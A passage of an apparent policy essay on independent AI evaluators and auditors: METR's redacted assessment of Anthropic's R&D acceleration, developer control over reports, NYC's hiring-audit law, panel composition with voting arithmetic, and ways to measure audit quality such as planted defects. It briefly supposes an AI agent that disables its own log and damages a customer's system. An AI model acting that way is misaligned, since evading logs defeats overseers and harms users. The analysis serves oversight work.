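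This applies only partly to auditors, because an auditor's "action" is its conclusion, which must be published to warn anyone. But an evaluator can keep its drafts, early guesses and internal votes private while the work is under way, so that its staff can make mistakes without the public watching. It can also make consequences more visible by recording its predictions and publishing how they turned out. Repeat tests, such as the back-checks in Gujarat, help for the same reason.

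Prat's model also has no client. Its expert wants to look competent but has no reason to favour anyone, so publicity does harm only by encouraging conformity. When an evaluator wants more work or access from the developer, secrecy may do more harm than conformity, because it hides any favourable treatment.

Some evidence suggests that publicity can help and harm at once. In 1993 members of the committee that sets US interest rates learned that the Federal Reserve had kept transcripts of their meetings and would publish them after a delay. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) used software to compare how members spoke before and after they learned this. Less experienced members, who had more reputation to build, seemed to prepare better but also conformed more. The study's measure of influence suggested that the better preparation mattered more than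 the conformity. Unlike paid auditors, these officials had no client to please. The transcripts also came out about five years after the meetings, so the result supports delayed publication more than live disclosure.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published a conclusion about Anthropic without most of the evidence behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up AI development, which matters because a large speed-up could make dangerous abilities appear suddenly. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people did the work and held about 15 interviews.

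METR's staff saw data on training, computing power and the test scores of unreleased models, along with Anthropic's own analyses and forecasts. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. METR also disclosed that members of the team disagreed.

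The main measurement behind this estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Since October 2025 the index has grown at about 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that employees in informal polls estimated that Anthropic's newest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast, and that METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence.

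Readers can question much of this, including whether 1.4 is a better estimate than 1.9 and whether the index overstates progress because it favours tasks that are easy to check. They have the least evidence on the most important forecast, which is whether a bottleneck will slow progress within 12 months. METR saw no convincing sign of one, but its view changed several times during the assessment, and it has little confidence in the answer. Readers have less evidence here because Anthropic redacted the analysis of those bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

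METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Even so, it acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than it considers ideal.

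Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risks METR is worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but was still weighing the pros and cons.

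The roadmap argument is serious, and it is strongest for technical details that a rival could copy. It is weaker for evidence about the size of the speed-up, from which a rival would learn little about how to achieve the same speed-up. Yet METR said the redactions also limited how it could communicate more detailed estimates. The argument also doesn't justify keeping the full report from a regulator or a second evaluator that can protect secrets.

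Outsiders also can't tell whether a self-interested redaction would make progress look faster or slower. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and evidence of rapid progress might please investors. But it might also embarrass the company's chief executive, who had just called for the industry to slow down.

METR's judgement matters more because the hidden evidence is ambiguous. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together. If the evidence were clear, the public would lose little by trusting METR's reading of it. As it is, other experts might reach a different conclusion, but Anthropic's redactions keep them from assessing the evidence themselves.

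A companion review reached a useful conclusion even though much of the evidence stayed private. METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below twofold and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a 1.97-fold speed-up from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and concluded that, overall, the public report understated the speed-up.

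METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Only someone who had read both versions could have made the comparison, and publishing the result did not require Anthropic to reveal how it trains its models.

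The two autumn reviews also show that a developer's power to censor doesn't predict how much it will censor. Anthropic could have blocked the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues but removed nothing from it, whereas it removed most of the key evidence from the November assessment. The October review drew on one internal report about whether models behave as intended, while the November assessment dealt with what makes Anthropic's research fast, which its competitors would like to know.

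### Who has the last word on a report?

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Reuters then reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded evaluators might take secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

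Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. Evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it redacts confidential information as standard practice and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

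Anthropic's reply confirms part of this account. A developer that approves an evaluator's first reports can learn how tough the evaluator is before deciding whether to give it more freedom. An evaluator that wants that freedom has a reason to be lenient in those reports, when the developer is watching most closely.

One source told Reuters that Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators had begun to change by 8 October. On 14 October, METR published its approach to risk assessment. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. METR also wants to be able to disclose whether a developer used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

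The next day Anthropic announced its terms for METR's embedded team, which limit redactions to narrow, predefined categories. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) says METR can publicly dispute a redaction only if it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. These terms are better than those for the November assessment, which McCandlish described as separate work that began well before. But Anthropic gave computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive information. If the predefined categories cover them, Anthropic could redact much the same evidence from a future report on acceleration.

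Developers can influence a report's wording as well as its redactions, and readers can't see softened wording the way they can see a blacked-out passage. In their report on the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research acknowledged changing the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to them. But they also admitted that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had shaped their drafting and editing choices.

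### Compulsory publication in New York City

A law can require a company to publish its audit results, but the company may still decide whether the law applies to it. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers automated tools that help employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses one must commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary on its website and notify candidates who live in the city.

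The summary has to include the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants and an "impact ratio" for each group by sex, race and ethnicity. If a tool selects 20% of men and 15% of women, the impact ratio for women is 15 divided by 20, or 0.75. American regulators have long treated ratios below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but doesn't require them to stop using a tool with a low one.

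Few employers published audit reports or the required notices. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5%, and notices from 13.

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can decide that the law doesn't apply. Outsiders can't see how much weight recruiters give the score, so they can't tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

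This discretion probably keeps the worst results unpublished. An employer with good ratios risks little by posting them. Posting bad ratios gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue, so an employer that has them has a strong reason to conclude that its recruiters use the tool only lightly. If many employers reason this way, the published audits will make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

Enforcement did little to correct this. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (Office of the New York State Comptroller, 2025) reports that the city's consumer protection department relied mainly on complaints and received two in two years. Applicants often have no way of knowing that a tool scored them, and operators at the city's helpline misdirected three quarters of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's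 auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

Local Law 144 therefore shows the effects of weak scope rules and weak enforcement more than the effects of publication. Illinois's audit law for AI developers avoids the weak scope rules, because it applies above a revenue threshold that outsiders can often check. But developers still have discretion over their safety frameworks and redactions.

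### Stopping short of full publication

Tiered reports give different readers different amounts of detail. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each of four developers, then a public one containing the confidential information they had agreed to release. The developers couldn't veto the public report, but until they approved the use of their information, they could withdraw without anyone announcing it. A developer that disliked its private report could therefore easily drop out.

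A tiered system works much better if someone other than the developer reads the full version. After inspecting an audit firm, for example, the PCAOB keeps its criticisms of the firm's quality controls private for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm hasn't addressed them by then. This lets the firm discuss its faults frankly while giving it a reason to fix them. An AI regulator could do the same with a much shorter deadline, since a developer may release several new models in a year.

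A redaction statement is most useful when it lists what the evaluator had to leave out and explains whether the omissions affect the conclusions. After METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, for example, Lucas Sato of METR wrote that the redactions covered details of a checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Sato added that none of them affected METR's conclusions.

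An evaluator that has read the full text can also judge the redactions. In October 2025, METR found that Anthropic's public reasons for redacting parts of a report on sabotage risk justified the redactions on balance, and that the public version marked them accurately. Such a review protects readers from a developer that removes unfavorable findings and claims they are trade secrets, if readers trust the evaluator.

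Redaction statements are much more informative when evaluators have to make them. Suppose developers remove important evidence from 20 of 100 reports, and evaluators disclose this in only half of those cases. Of the 90 reports without a statement, 10 are still missing important evidence, and readers can't tell which. If evaluators had to state in every report whether important evidence had been removed, readers would have more reason to believe that nothing important was missing when an evaluator said so.

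The evaluator must also decide which redactions are important enough to mention. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR noted redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It admitted that this judgment was subjective, and that developers had removed some interesting supporting details without a note in the text. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It explained that its work depends on strong relationships with them. A second evaluator with access to the full text could check how often such choices favoured the developer.

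Developers can sometimes publish evidence of a result without revealing how they achieved it. In November 2026 OpenAI released figures on how well its models predict text during pretraining, the early stage of learning from huge amounts of data. METR observed that the models' error measure had fallen several times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025, and discussed what further data would help to interpret the change. Such figures don't explain what caused the improvement, but outside researchers can analyse them without asking OpenAI's permission. Anthropic may have good reasons not to release similar figures, but it is now harder to argue that releasing them is too risky for any developer.

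An evaluator can also publish a finding that the evidence is insufficient. In May 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's February analysis of the risks of automated research and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR criticized the sample size, framing and coarse questions of the staff survey Anthropic had relied on. This kind of finding exposes no secrets and doesn't require the evaluator to prove that a model is dangerous, and the developer has to produce better evidence to get a better verdict.

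A finding of insufficient evidence puts pressure on a developer that wants to reassure people, such as one that needs a favourable audit before a release, but much less on a developer that would rather nobody discussed the subject. If METR had withheld its November estimate because the public couldn't see the evidence, Anthropic's redactions would have kept the alarming conclusion private as well. Evaluators should therefore require more public evidence for a claim that a model is safe than for a warning that it may not be. A regulator could reinforce this by treating a safety threshold as crossed until the developer shows someone outside the company enough evidence that it hasn't been.

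## Does a wider range of participants improve the judgement?

A wider range of participants usually helps a body choose what to test. It is much less certain to help the body judge technical evidence, because several poorly informed members can outvote the one who knows the answer.

### Four ways to take part

Suppose an evaluator is examining a tool that screens job applications. People who have been out of work through illness could take part at four stages. They could suggest testing whether the tool marks applicants down for gaps in employment. They could provide their own applications and rejections as evidence. They could sit on the panel that judges whether the pattern in the results is due to chance. They could vote on whether employers may go on using the tool.

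Their experience is directly useful at the first two stages. Judging the results requires knowledge of statistics, which they may not have. The final decision depends partly on values, such as how much unfairness to accept in return for faster hiring, and statisticians have no special authority on that.

| Stage | What breadth can add | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Harms that specialists overlook | More questions than anyone has time to answer |
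| Supplying evidence | Facts about how people really use the system | Most of the evidence comes from people with the time and confidence to complain |
| Judging evidence | Errors that differ from the specialists' errors | Untrained members outvote trained ones |
| Deciding | A say for the people who bear the risk | Delay, and control by whoever can afford to attend |

The stages also differ in how much confidential material participants need to see. People can propose questions without seeing any, but those who judge the evidence may need to see all of it. A body can therefore consult hundreds of people about its questions while showing a developer's confidential material to only a few. Keeping that second group small reduces the risk of a leak. If each person with access had an independent 1% chance of leaking the material, a panel of five would have about a 5% chance of a leak and a panel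 of thirty about 26%.

### Questions that specialists didn't ask

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tests face-recognition software, but for years it did not measure whether the software worked equally well for different groups of people. According to *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), it began to do so after *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit in which outside researchers compared commercial systems' accuracy by sex and skin tone. NIST found that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

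NIST plainly had the skill to measure the difference but hadn't asked whether there was one. This is good evidence for letting outsiders help choose what a body tests, but it doesn't show that outsiders would have judged the results better than NIST's staff. The case also doesn't show how often outsiders raise false alarms, because Raji and colleagues picked it as an example of official failure.

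Companies that audit themselves have another reason to ask narrow questions, because some problems are easier to measure and fix than others. Raji and colleagues report that critics accused Twitter, Facebook and the hiring software company HireVue of focusing on fairness while drawing attention away from privacy, misinformation and whether the products worked at all. Companies also listen to their customers, who may not be the people at risk. A firm that sells prediction software to the police will hear much more from police officers than from the people they stop.

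Complaints are a cheap way to gather evidence from a wide range of people. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes did at later inspections. But a complaints line open to everyone may still miss some groups. Residents of poor and minority neighbourhoods, for example, are less likely to use city hotlines to report problems with their streets. Early complaints to the US consumer finance regulator, however, came, if anything, more often from minority neighbourhoods. With AI, people also may not know that a system has made a decision about them, a problem already seen with New York City's hiring law. An evaluator that relies on complaints should therefore also seek out people who haven't complained.

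Some groups can take part in the tests themselves. Kalkar, Gabriella Waters and their colleagues describe Waters's framework, in which people with disabilities join the teams that try to make a system fail. Under the framework, evaluators also test the system in the homes and workplaces where people use it.

Journalists, academics and campaigners found many of the best-known faults in automated systems without being invited onto any audit or evaluation body, often at legal risk. Facebook, for example, sent a cease-and-desist demand to New York University researchers who were studying how it delivered advertisements. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* points out that people who find security flaws in ordinary software have reporting channels, legal protection and sometimes rewards, while people who find flaws in general-purpose AI mostly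 don't yet. With such protection, anyone could investigate a question of their choice, at least on public products, without first persuading a committee that it matters.

### What breadth costs

Six weeks of consultation before every evaluation would use up most of the time between a leading developer's releases, which is about two months. An evaluator could instead consult once a year on a standing list of questions and still be free to add questions of its own.

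Open meetings also favour organisations that can afford to send someone. A standards committee might meet for 20 days a year and expect another 40 days of reading. A large developer can hire someone solely for this work, but for a tenants' association with two employees, one seat would take up about an eighth of its staff's working time. After a year or two, the committee may still be formally open to everyone but consist mostly of companies. Paying members for their time would help, but it would give whoever pays them some of the influence that clients have over the auditors they hire.

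The other common argument for breadth is legitimacy, the idea that people will more readily accept a finding if someone like them had a say in it. That seems plausible for decisions about values, but the public may care more about expertise when the findings are technical. In a Fathom survey cited by Kalkar and colleagues, 56% of Americans trusted "independent subject matter experts" to develop guardrails for AI. Fathom campaigns for bodies staffed by such experts, so its survey deserves some caution.

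A company can also use another organization's name to gain legitimacy it hasn't earned. Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups" according to a method used by the American Civil Liberties Union. The claim didn't address the main complaint against Clearview, which was about how it had collected images of people's faces. A community group that joins an audit could likewise have its name attached to a conclusion it had little power to influence. The group can protect itself by insisting on the right to publish a dissent.

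### When more votes make a panel worse

In a hypothetical example, an expert judges whether AI models are dangerous and is right 80% of the time. A reformer adds two less knowledgeable members, who are each right 55% of the time. All three make their errors independently, and the majority decides.

The panel can reach the right answer in two ways. Either the expert is right and at least one newcomer agrees, or the expert is wrong and both newcomers are right:

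0.8 × (1 − 0.45 × 0.45) = 0.638

0.2 × 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.0605

Although both newcomers are right more than half the time, adding them cuts accuracy from the expert's 80% to about 70%. Each newcomer would have to be right two-thirds of the time for the panel to match the expert.

Weighting the votes by accuracy removes the loss. The expert's odds of being right are 4 to 1, and each newcomer's are about 1.2 to 1. When the newcomers agree, their combined odds are about 1.5 to 1, so the expert's vote still decides and the panel is still right 80% of the time. It would take seven such newcomers, all in agreement, to outweigh the expert.

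Now suppose the expert depends on the developer and is right only 40% of the time when a model really is dangerous. On those models, the majority is right with probability

0.4 × 0.7975 + 0.6 × 0.3025 = 0.5005

or about 50% of the time. The newcomers who made the first panel worse now improve its accuracy on dangerous models by ten percentage points. Weighted voting does harm here if the weights still reflect the expert's reputation for being right 80% of the time, because the expert's vote then decides every case and accuracy drops back to 40%. The value of breadth therefore depends on how independent the expert is and on how the panel counts its votes.

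Even with a dependent expert, the wider panel raises more false alarms. Suppose 20 of 100 models are dangerous, and the expert is still right about 80% of the safe ones. Alone, the expert catches 8 dangerous models and raises 16 false alarms. The panel catches 10 and raises about 24. It therefore raises eight more false alarms to catch two more dangerous models, and is better only if missing a dangerous model is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. That could easily be the case for a model that can attack computer networks, but probably isn't for one that sorts holiday photographs. An expert who leans towards good news would also be right about more than 80% of safe models, which makes the panel look a little worse by comparison.

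To weight votes properly, a body needs to know how accurate its members are, and few AI evaluators have a track record that outsiders can check. Kalkar and colleagues suggest copying forensic laboratories, which test their staff on cases with known answers. An evaluator's managers could mix simulated cases into ordinary work so that reviewers don't know which are tests, for example by planting a known fault in one of every 20 monitoring systems that a team reviews. Simulated cases wouldn't fully reveal dependence on a developer, though, because an evaluator gains nothing from being lenient about a fault the developer didn't make.

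The example also assumed that the members' errors were independent. If the two newcomers always vote alike, perhaps because they rely on the same briefing, they form a majority and the panel is right 55% of the time, however the expert votes. If they always defer to the expert, the panel's judgement is simply the expert's, even though all three members sign the report.

### When evaluators think alike

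Shared errors can undermine a panel of specialists too. If three experts are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right in about 90% of cases, and all three are wrong in only 0.8%. Suppose instead that in half of all cases they rely on a common assumption, so that they are either all right or all wrong. The majority's accuracy falls only to about 85%, but the experts are unanimously wrong in about 10% of cases, 13 times as often as before. Their unanimity is therefore much weaker evidence that they are right than it would be if their errors were independent.

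Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva raise this concern about AI evaluators in the Center for Democracy and Technology's report on third-party assessment. As quoted by Kalkar and colleagues, they see "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' employees. The two groups often share professional networks and "similar schools of thought" about the risks of AI. They fear that a "monoculture" would weaken scrutiny. A rule against taking developers' money would not prevent this, because people can share a developer's assumptions without being paid by it.

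The overlap in careers is well documented, but there is little evidence of how it affects findings. People with similar training may agree because they are right, and they don't always agree. METR's own team disagreed about how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. A direct test would give the same evidence to teams with different backgrounds, say one from a leading evaluator and one of bank examiners and accident investigators, and compare their findings. If the second team kept finding faults the first had missed, the fear of monoculture would have much better support.

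Critics of the leading evaluators have networks too. The working group listed in Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* includes Miranda Bogen, who was among those who warned of a monoculture, and Rumman Chowdhury, who, with co-authors, quoted the warning. Other members come from Microsoft, the software company Intuit and a British government department. These connections don't disprove the warning, but in a field this small, a body that wants opinions formed separately will probably have to recruit from other professions.

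Readers of evaluation reports often can't tell how independent the auditors' opinions are of one another. *Audit Cards* (2025) examined published reports and found that most left out the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and the access they had. It proposes a standard summary of who the auditors are, what they examined, their methods and resources, how they protected the integrity of the process and who reviewed the work. Reassuring reports from three organizations are weaker evidence if all the lead authors used to work on the same team, and such a summary would let readers notice this.

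A body can also wait longer before showing participants each other's opinions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. In September 2025, 272 experts began rating matters such as who was most vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for dealing with it. In October and November they saw how everyone had answered and why, without names, and could change their ratings. For vulnerability and responsibility, the researchers counted a result as consensus only if more than 60% of experts chose the middle rating and at least 90% were within one point of it.

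Hiding participants' names stops them from deferring to a famous colleague. Showing them the spread of answers may still pull them towards the middle, so agreement in later rounds is weaker evidence than the same level of agreement in the first. An evaluation panel could easily collect independent first answers by having each member write down a verdict and reasons before anyone speaks.

### A standing board for audit standards

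*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) proposes an AI Audit Standards Board that would set standards for audits and keep revising them. Developers, auditors, regulators and the public would all take part, including people who benefit from AI systems and people harmed by them.

The case for a permanent board is that AI changes too quickly for fixed standards. Within a year, ChatGPT moved to a new model and gained the ability to interpret and produce images, so an audit written for the original version would have missed much of what the product did. A single public consultation would go out of date just as fast. The board would therefore rely mainly on broad principles, with detailed rules that it could change as needed.

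The board's standards would cover how a company works as well as what its models do. Auditors would look at how the company collects training data and whether staff can raise concerns, and might survey employees about the risks they see. Manheim and colleagues also want auditors to report a dangerous fault even if the developer fixes it before release. Otherwise a developer could use the audit as free quality control, and the public would never learn that the developer's own checks had failed.

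The best argument for including outsiders on such a board is that they don't depend on developers for work. Manheim and colleagues accept that auditors may have to sign confidentiality agreements, but think the agreements themselves should be public, so that readers know what an auditor can't tell them. An auditor can't easily insist on this alone, because the developer can hire someone less demanding. Regulators and members of the public can push the board to require it without risking any business. If the board does, and auditors follow its standards, the developer can't avoid the requirement by changing auditors.

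The proposal leaves open how members would vote, who would fund the board and whether it would also accredit auditors. Manheim and colleagues think a coalition that includes developers and governments should settle these matters. But whoever settles them will largely determine whether the board is independent, and developers would be among the coalition's best-prepared members.

The paper is also unclear about how much power the board would have. In one place, it treats audits as a source of facts that lawmakers and the public can act on. In another, standards groups define tests that a model must pass before its development or release can continue. Developers would have far more to gain from controlling a board that could block a model, so its membership and voting rules would need much stronger protection.

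Manheim and colleagues point to standards bodies in accounting, aviation, nuclear power and medicine as precedents, but offer little measurement of how much those bodies improved audits. The record in accounting is mixed. The United States had had an independent board for accounting standards for almost thirty years when Enron collapsed. Good standards are of limited use if the auditor applying them is afraid of losing the client. Manheim and colleagues acknowledge that their board wouldn't solve industry capture.

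### Developers as participants

Excluding developers would lose a lot of knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, argues that internal teams know their systems deeply and that outside assessors can add to their work but not replace it. The forum has an interest in saying so, but an engineer who built a monitoring system can often explain in minutes what an outsider would need days to work out. Manheim and colleagues add that companies that help to write standards are more likely to believe in them. A company that regards an audit as a nuisance may fix the specific fault the auditor found without addressing its cause.

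The danger is greatest when developers help to choose the questions, because even an honest auditor can then produce an accurate but irrelevant report. Raji and colleagues describe a "cooperative audit" in which Pymetrics, a maker of hiring software, helped to shape the questions its auditors would ask. HireVue controlled the scope of its own audit and had its public relations staff handle communication about the results.

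Developers can also learn too much about a test. Manheim and colleagues mention FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for AI models. Its creators at Epoch AI gave OpenAI access to the questions and many of the answers, and did not say so publicly at first. Even a developer that never trains on the problems can use them to choose among versions of its model, which makes the score less meaningful.

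Under Kalkar and colleagues' levy scheme, companies could offer technical advice when the fund administrator invites bids for an evaluation, but could not vote on who wins. The two heart associations have a similar rule for experts with ties to a competing manufacturer.

An example with invented numbers shows why the line between advising and voting makes sense. Three independent experts, each right 80% of the time, correctly identify a dangerous model about 90% of the time by majority vote. If a company representative who always votes "safe" replaces one of them, both remaining experts have to be right, which happens only 64% of the time. The company could instead advise all three experts without voting. If its advice raises each expert's accuracy to 85%, the panel identifies about 94% of dangerous models. Even if slanted advice lowers their accuracy on dangerous models to 70%, the panel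 still identifies about 78%.

So a developer without a vote can still do harm, though less in this example. The panel can limit the harm further by asking for the developer's advice in writing, publishing as much of it as confidentiality allows, and inviting someone else to respond. Former employees would be good candidates, since they may know the systems well and no longer report to the managers who built them.

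### Who gets to run the tests

Governments already share AI evaluations across borders, partly because a model may behave differently in different languages. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has published conclusions from an international network of similar institutes. The network recommends testing across languages and cultures because safeguards may not work equally well everywhere.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines what each member did in the network's three published joint exercises, which involved ten institutes between November 2024 and July 2025. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. In an exercise on languages, for instance, Singapore ran all the tests for ten languages, wrote the guide for labelling the answers and led the analysis. Kenya, the network's only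 African member, labelled and analysed the Kiswahili answers.

Kenya had a larger part in the next exercise, which tested AI agents. It wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and only one other institute outside the leaders contributed new tasks. Kenya's tasks covered risks that matter there and that the leaders might have left out. But Kenya didn't set the scoring, and the published records don't show it running a model in any of the exercises. Of the four institutes that helped substantially with the design without leading, it was the only one that didn't run models.

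The exercise used AI systems to grade the agents' performance, and the grading was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute belonged to the network. The people best placed to notice bad grading in these languages had the least control over the graders. Adan and colleagues add that the records can't establish that this division of labour caused the errors.

Money doesn't fully explain who runs the tests. Canada, a rich country, has no documented history of running models in these exercises either. Canada and Kenya may both have preferred to specialize. The study also relies on published documents, which may omit some of what the smaller participants did.

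Adan and colleagues found a similar pattern in twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. In five, Africans designed the work but relied on others for computing power and models, or ran no models at all. The study rated African evaluators as highly independent in only two projects, and in both they controlled the design and the resources. Evaluators who controlled only the design were rated "partial" at most. The study's definition of independence partly explains this result, because it includes being able to run and repeat a test. The study also chose projects with enough public documentation to analyse, so they may not be typical.

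Lack of equipment wasn't always the obstacle. A study led from Barcelona needed only a single consumer-grade graphics card and used ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African countries. Ten African clinicians and researchers received credit as co-authors for collecting images. Of the four stages, the African institutions took part only in supplying evidence, with no role in the study's design or analysis.

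To change this, Adan and colleagues propose that each participant in a joint exercise lead at least one category of harm, decide how to score it, and get direct access to the models for several years. They also propose that someone check automated graders separately in each language. Checking the graders looks like the easiest of these to adopt, because no institute has to give up control. Letting each participant lead a category would take more coordination, and a new institute might do it badly at first, but it would produce some of the independent judgement that a monoculture lacks.

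Strict standards for independence can make the inequality worse. The study could compare eight African projects with AEF-1, the evaluators' list of minimum conditions. None of the eight documents meeting all the conditions, although few academic evaluations anywhere would. If governments accepted only evaluations that met every condition, they would exclude most of the people who can tell whether a safeguard works in Kiswahili. Funders could pay for some of what is missing, and it needn't be expensive. One of the two most independent projects, by Sunbird AI in Uganda, used only about 20 hours of computing on advanced chips for its main study. Access to unreleased models is harder to arrange, and none of the twelve projects documents having had it.

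## How can one tell whether a change has made an audit body better?

The most direct way to tell whether a change has improved an audit body is to test the body on problems with known answers, both before and after the change. The easiest numbers to collect, such as the count of adverse findings, can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to quality.

### Why the obvious measures mislead

Suppose an evaluator reported ten serious problems last year and five this year. Developers may have built safer models, the evaluator may have searched less carefully, or it may have found ten problems again and reported only half of them. The number of reported problems equals the number that exist multiplied by the share the evaluator finds and the share of those it reports. A reader who sees only the number reported can't tell which of the three changed.

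The number of serious incidents doesn't depend on what the evaluator chooses to report, but such incidents are too rare to be a good measure. Suppose an industry has one a year on average, and a reform halves the rate. The chance of a year without an incident would then be 61%, but it would be 37% even without the reform. Detecting the improvement reliably would take more than 40 years of records before the reform and as many after it.

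Financial auditing still has this difficulty. The PCAOB has overseen the auditors of listed American companies for more than 20 years, but Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026) reports that one of its board members asked whether the PCAOB should adopt a formal definition of audit quality.

### Measures that work better

| Measure | What it mainly tests | Main weakness |
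|---|---|---|
| A second team repeats the audit | Discovery, and candour if the second team has no reason to please the developer | Both teams may miss the same problems |
| Planted defects | Discovery | Real defects may be harder to find |
| Blind proficiency tests | Discovery in everyday work | Test cases are hard to disguise |
| Inspection of auditors' files | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and whether auditors left anything out | The files contain only what auditors kept |
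| Later incidents compared with earlier reports | Discovery, candour and uptake | There are few incidents, and hindsight makes warnings look obvious |
| Share of recommendations carried out | Uptake | Easy recommendations raise the score |

Repeat audits can catch false readings, as the back-checks in Gujarat did, and can also provide an estimate of how many problems nobody has found. Suppose one team finds 12 problems in a developer's systems, a second team finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The first team found 6 of the second team's 10, so its detection rate is about 60%, and the total is about 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20. The teams found 16 between them, so about 4 remain unfound. This assumes that the teams search independently. If both notice mainly the obvious problems, their lists will overlap more, and the calculation will overstate the first team's detection rate.

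Blind tests matter because people work harder when they expect to be checked. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* found that accounting firms' inspections of their own work are often predictable, and that teams concentrate their effort on the audits that inspectors end up choosing. After a good rating, the teams returned to their earlier level of effort. Simulated cases mixed into ordinary work avoid this problem if they are well disguised. For example, the police can help a forensic laboratory by submitting a prepared sample as if it came from a real case.

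After an incident, investigators can check the earlier reports to find where the process failed. If an agent that disables its own log later damages a customer's system, the evaluator may never have tested for log tampering, may have tested and missed it, may have found it and softened the report, or may have reported it to a developer that did nothing. A handful of such reviews can't reliably show how often each kind of failure occurs, but they can show which kind to look into first. Near misses are more common than disasters, so reviewing them can provide more cases.

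The share of recommendations that a developer carries out should be weighted by importance. Without weighting, a developer that carries out 18 of 20 minor recommendations and neither of the 2 serious ones has a rate of 82%. Someone other than the developer should also check that each fix works.

### A test with 20 planted defects

Suppose a third party plants 20 defects in a copy of a developer's monitoring system, and an auditor finds 12. The estimated detection rate is 12 ÷ 20, or 60%. But 20 is a small sample, and a common formula for the 95% interval (the Wilson interval) is

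(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

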